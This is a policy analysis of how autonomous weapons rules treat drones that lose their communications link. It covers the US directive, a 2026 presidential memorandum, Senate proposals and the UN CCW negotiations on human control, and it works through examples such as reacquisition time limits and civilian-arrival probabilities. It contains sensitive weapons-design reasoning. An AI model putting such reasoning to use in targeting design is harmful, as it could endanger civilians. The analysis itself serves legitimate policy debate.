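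The rule for missiles that lock on after launch suggests a better test, which is how likely the software is to find something other than the selected target. A lorry travelling at 15 metres a second can be up to 75 metres from where the drone last saw it after five seconds, and up to 450 metres after 30 seconds, which makes the area to search 36 times as large. On an empty road the drone may still find only one lorry in that area, but in a town it could find dozens. A designer could therefore let the drone search for a few seconds and then make it break off. The directive would permit such a time limit but does not specifically require one for reacquisition.

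A drone that searches an approved area is autonomous, because the commander has chosen a place and a type of target but no particular target. The commander's approval of the mission does not change this or replace the senior officials' review of the weapon. But a drone sent to find a particular tank column that its operator has selected could still be semi-autonomous.

The 2012 sentence on lost communications did not apply to autonomous weapons, so it gave no protection in this third case. Once the senior officials had approved such a drone, it would still have been allowed to choose targets while jammed. The 2023 version also allows this, until the drone reaches its limits of time or area.

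### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, 2026) ordered the defence secretary on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The department must then review it every year. The memorandum does not mention lost communications.

No published update had been found by early December 2026. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without making it public. It is therefore unknown whether the revision restores the 2012 sentence, keeps the 2023 rule on autonomous modes or replaces both.

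The memorandum argues for speed on the grounds that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rival countries kept building autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It presents AI as a way to protect American troops and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems.

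It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who has lost the link can do neither. Another clause is meant to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. That clause seems aimed mainly at suppliers, but jamming can also degrade a weapon. A designer could satisfy it by building a drone that can finish its mission without a link, but this would make the drone less controllable. The new directive would have to specify which requirement takes priority.

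The argument about bureaucracy is hard to assess without records of the reviews. If no weapon had needed a review by 2019, the review itself cannot have delayed many weapons before then. It could still have slowed development indirectly if engineers left out autonomous functions to avoid a review. The department can already obtain a waiver for an urgent need, so the administration would have to show why that is not enough.

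The Pentagon has other reasons to want a quick revision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new command, which is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and its leaders will need to know which of them require senior review.

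Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure. This approach suits lost links well because the distinction between a target a person selected and one the software selected still applies when the radio fails. However, the directive lacks a rule for reacquisition and a clear statement of whether supervision must survive jamming.

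### Senator Gallego's objections

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update that weakened safeguards could lead to mistaken attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze those risks.

He argues that an ally might restrict US access to its bases or airspace after a fatal mistake by an American weapon. That possibility would give an adversary a reason to cause such a mistake by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Jamming and spoofing are obvious ways to try, so testers need to examine weapons under deliberate interference as well as ordinary link failures.

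Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. They covered:

- how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops
- whether the department had assessed adversaries' interest in using such incidents to undermine US access to allied territory
- how it was balancing speed against the risk of manipulation
- what protected civilians in countries that host American forces
- whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory
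- which staff were working to prevent and respond to civilian harm

Gallego's letter slightly overstates the safeguards in the existing directive. He wrote that its procedures "ensure" that weapons function as intended, but the department had replaced that word in 2023. He also wrote that the directive requires weapons to "allow for termination", which is true of supervised weapons but less clearly true of a semi-autonomous drone after jamming. His concern about weakening the safeguards is still reasonable, because the existing ones leave gaps.

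### The Senate committee's proposed rules

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into legal requirements. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York who is behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill refers to human judgement but does not spell out what that would involve.

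The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July. That is the latest confirmed step. The rules would become law only if they survived votes in the Senate and House and the president signed the bill or Congress overrode his veto.

The same article describes a dispute that had already drawn attention to the issue. In January, Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. If the law is the only limit on use, its content matters more, and a directive that the department can rewrite by itself is a weak substitute for a law.

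A duty to report incidents could be especially useful when links are lost. The public learned about most of the Navy's drone boat failures in 2025 through leaked documents and anonymous sources, and regular reports could let Congress compare such cases. But the duty's reach would depend on how the law defines an incident. A rule written for autonomous weapons might not require the Pentagon to report that a jammed semi-autonomous drone had locked onto the wrong lorry. A law that required human judgement without defining how much would also leave unclear whether an operator's approval given before the jamming began is enough.

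## United Nations proposals on human control of weapons

The American directive binds only the US Department of Defense. For more than ten years, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether all countries need common rules for weapons that select their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a text about human control, but in November the member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

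### The text on judgement and control

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of such a weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by an operator.

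Under the word "capable", a drone that normally waits for its operator but can choose targets when jammed would probably count as autonomous even while the link works, because it always has that capability. A drone that can only follow a target its operator has locked on to probably would not count. Sari warns that the word could also cover sensors and other parts of a network just because they could contribute to an attack.

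The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and lists measures for doing so, but he did not read out the limits. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

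*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS dated 18 December, shows the kind of limits under negotiation, though the adopted wording may differ. Its central sentence states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It then lists five measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must".

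| Subject | What states should ensure | Effect on a weapon that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Someone must have made the assessment beforehand |
| Effects | Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks | The limits still apply |
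| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention | It cannot extend its own time or area |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | A built-in timer may be enough |
| Place and target | The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | It needs navigation that works under jamming |

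The "and/or" in the deactivation clause would let a state field a weapon that nobody can stop remotely, provided it shuts itself down. Like the US directive, the draft sets no maximum for time or area.

States were still arguing over these measures in the group's final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial speech-recognition transcript, covers one afternoon of that debate. The chair had proposed dropping the limit on the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back. Norway argued that requiring new authorisation after a set number of attacks keeps the results close to what the commander intended. Such a limit would be especially useful under jamming, because the weapon can count its own attacks without a communications link.

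The United States objected to the requirement to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", because the laws of war set no general time limits on weapons. It preferred measures, "to the extent feasible", to deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, and also proposed feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack. But jamming can make intervention infeasible, so a state might argue that the duty no longer applies when the operator loses control.

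China said that some small weapons deactivate automatically after losing their link, but it wanted the clause to call for deactivation and self-destruction only "as needed".

### What the review conference decided

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

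The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, Russia had accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose its form. Israel also considers existing law sufficient.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 supporters, but according to JURIST that count includes states that are merely open to negotiating such an instrument. The UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's members to complete the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations".

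Fewer states had endorsed the text itself as a starting point. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 by September, compared with the 42 that had joined a Brazilian statement a year earlier. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also considered the adopted report a sufficient basis for negotiations but thought it understated the group's progress.

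The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. States now have a mandate to write an instrument, which they did not have before, but a single state can still prevent it from becoming law.

### Stopping the weapon or limiting it in advance

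In the group's final week, the chair proposed changing the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the older order could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan opposed it because "control" without the word "human" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Belgium responded that the older phrase was already a compromise, because many states had started by asking for "meaningful human control".

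The dispute over word order is about when people must exercise control. The chair's proposal let them exercise it "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that the attack would comply with the law.

Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. None of these requires anyone to supervise the weapon during the attack. Singapore thought a duty to retain control throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's software may be able to abort later than a person could.

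Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission or oversight from a distance. It argued that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to recognise a surrender or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Pakistan objected more narrowly that, under the chair's wording, a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

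Ireland proposed that people must be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Norway supported a version that would apply "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Norway said this did not mean constant direct control, but that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

The two camps partly agree. Norway accepts that limits set in advance are sometimes enough, and the United States accepts that people should intervene when feasible. They disagree about using a weapon that could need a new human decision when operators cannot contact it. Norway's wording appears to rule out its use where this is likely, while the American wording would allow it.

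In the same debate, the ICRC took a position between the two sides. It held that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC therefore treats limits on targets, time and area as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, whereas Australia and Israel treat them as options that depend on the circumstances.

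The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian object can become a lawful target through its use, as when soldiers occupy a school, but it may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is less likely to change status, so approval to attack one stays valid longer.

### What makes control meaningful

Article 36 (2024), a British organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, told the expert group that states must not permit any weapon that lacks meaningful human control. It introduced that phrase to the debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the original argument in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The paper starts from the premises that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to use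 force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

The second premise explains the word "meaningful". A person who cannot tell what the weapon is about to hit does not have meaningful control, even with a working link and a stop button. Roff and Moyes required reliable and predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and an accountable person. Their account covers both preparation before an attack and possible action during it, but does not settle which should take priority if the link fails.

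The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they can recognise as their own. Their account has two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If its commander would have reason to call off an attack when civilians appear, the system should call it off.
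- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

The "system" here includes the people and organisations involved as well as the machine, so an operator who sees civilians and stops the attack can satisfy the tracking condition. Software that recognises civilians and breaks off the attack could also satisfy it without a live link, and having a link does not guarantee that the condition is met.

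The tracing condition rules out handovers like the one to the Grand Forks crew, who were at the controls but did not know how their aircraft would respond to their commands. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch wanted the draft text to restore a clause from an earlier version that called for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

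Tracking is hard to test because engineers cannot list every event that would make a commander stop an attack, such as soldiers surrendering or a farmer abandoning a tractor beside a tank. By contrast, they can test whether software recognises a bus in many kinds of weather.

### A bus on an empty road

A hypothetical case shows how these accounts differ. A commander studies a two-kilometre stretch of road, sees no civilians and sends a drone to attack any tank that appears there in the next ten minutes. Jamming cuts the link in both directions in the second minute, and a bus arrives in the sixth. The drone is authorized to attack for another four minutes, and no one can send it information about the bus.

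If control requires a person who can supervise and stop the weapon, human control ended in the second minute. The drone should then have broken off its attack, and the bus would have been safe. Sri Lanka's position leans toward this requirement. But under this rule, an enemy could protect every tank on the road with a jammer, just as jammers are used against attack drones in Ukraine.

If people can exercise control in advance, the link failure does not end that control. The question is then whether the commander could reasonably expect the three limits to keep the attack lawful for ten minutes. An empty road at the start is weak evidence of this because vehicles may arrive later, so the commander also needs to know how often vehicles use the road.

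Suppose that civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per minute. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the link failing is

1 − exp(−*rt*).

| Time the drone continues after losing contact | One vehicle an hour | One vehicle a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| 3 minutes | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 8 minutes, as in the example | 12.5% | 0.6% |

The same ten-minute approval may therefore be reasonable on a road that civilians have abandoned but reckless on one with an hourly bus. The size of the area also matters, because a bus travelling at 15 metres a second takes more than two minutes to cross the two-kilometre stretch but only 33 seconds to cross 500 metres. These calculations assume that past traffic is a good guide, which it may not be if nearby fighting sends people fleeing along the road.

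Limiting a drone's targets protects bus passengers from only some dangers. If the drone may attack only tanks, it should ignore a bus, and the remaining risk is that its software mistakes the bus for a tank. The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature would make it unlawful to program the drone to attack buses, even ones that sometimes carry soldiers. The December draft's phrase "military objects" is less clear on this point.

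But suppose a tank appears in the seventh minute, right beside the bus. The software correctly identifies it as the kind of target the commander approved. However, the commander approved an attack on an empty road and might have refused one that would kill 30 passengers. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Better recognition of tanks does not help with that judgement. Either a person has to judge proportionality again, or the drone has to break off whenever an unexpected vehicle comes near the target.

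Norway pointed to Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. The article also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once the link is jammed, the commander cannot learn of either problem. On a narrow reading, losing the link would therefore excuse the commander from a duty that a working link would have imposed. The poor incentive this gives armies is a good argument for Norway's insistence on capacity. A defender of advance approval could reply that the commander must consider possible link failure before launch, and that approving the mission without doing so would already breach the duty of care.

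Whether the drone meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition depends on what it does when the bus arrives. If it breaks off the attack, it responds, even without a link, to a reason that its commander would accept. If it attacks the tank regardless, it fails the condition. A crude rule to abandon the attack whenever another vehicle approaches would protect the bus, but it would also call off some attacks needlessly because of empty lorries.

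The tracing condition depends on whether the commander knew that the drone would continue for eight minutes without contact, and how it would treat a bus. If the commander knew both, there is someone to answer for the decision. If the commander believed that the drone would stop when jammed, the commander approved a different mission from the one the drone carried out.

It is difficult to hold anyone accountable even when the commander understood the drone. Sri Lanka noted that war crimes generally depend on a person's intent and knowledge. The commander neither intended to kill the passengers nor knew they were there, so if the limits were reasonable, a court might find nobody criminally responsible. The December draft would still hold states and individuals responsible for their decisions and require states to investigate possible violations. The investigation would then examine the choice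 of ten minutes and what the drone did after losing its link.

The drone in the example could apparently satisfy the December draft's measures, since it has a target type, a time limit and an area, and can deactivate itself after ten minutes. It is less clear whether it meets the more general requirement for context-appropriate control. States could reduce the danger by requiring two time limits, one for the whole mission and a shorter one that starts when the link fails. If the shorter limit had been one minute, the drone would have stopped in the third minute, three minutes before the bus arrived.

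A short limit on how long a weapon may operate without contact makes less sense for Singapore's air-defence weapon, which may have only seconds to stop a missile. But the crew is often beside such a weapon. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that users in the same place as a weapon can notice changes around them and deactivate it. Air-defence weapons also have simple targets, such as missiles in the sky. The case for letting them fire without human approval of each attack therefore does not extend to a drone that searches a distant road for ten minutes.

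### A link that works too slowly

Suppose instead that the link is slow but not jammed. The operator sees the bus and can send a stop command, but both the picture and the command arrive late. Nigeria and Bangladesh warned against human involvement that is only nominal or procedural, and a delayed link could easily produce it. The operator would appear to be in charge, and might take the blame, without being able to change the result.

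Even with the same operator and link, whether the operator can stop an attack depends on how soon the weapon will hit its target. If the link has a round-trip delay of 1.5 seconds and the operator needs five seconds to understand the picture and respond, a stop command takes effect 6.5 seconds after a bus appears. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that is 300 metres from its target when the bus appears will hit in 12 seconds, so the command arrives 5.5 seconds before impact. If the drone is only 100 metres away, it will hit in four seconds, and the command arrives 2.5 seconds too late.

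Finland's remark about the point of no return offers one reply. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet people generally accept that the gunner controls the attack by deciding to fire. On this view, delay moves the point of no return a few seconds earlier. The comparison works if the operator decides before that point with enough information, but not if a commander approves a looser mission in the belief that the operator can stop it later, because a gunner knows that the shell cannot be recalled.

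A slow link can also give an operator real control over the mission but not over the last seconds of an attack. If the bus is travelling at 15 metres a second, an operator who sees it a kilometre from the search area has more than a minute to suspend the search. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for that decision. Norway's test fits this case well because it depends on whether a new judgement can reach the weapon in time.

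Requiring the operator to approve the target before the weapon attacks would be safer, but the approval may be out of date when it arrives. A bus could travel almost 100 metres in the 6.5 seconds between the capture of the picture and the arrival of the operator's approval. The weapon would need to check how old the approved picture was and reject an approval that arrived too late.

Before using a weapon, an army could measure how much control its operators have over it. It could have them supervise simulated attacks over a link with realistic delays, add a civilian bus to the simulation at unpredictable moments, and count how many stop commands arrive before impact. If most arrive too late, the commander should approve missions as though operators could not stop an attack once it began.
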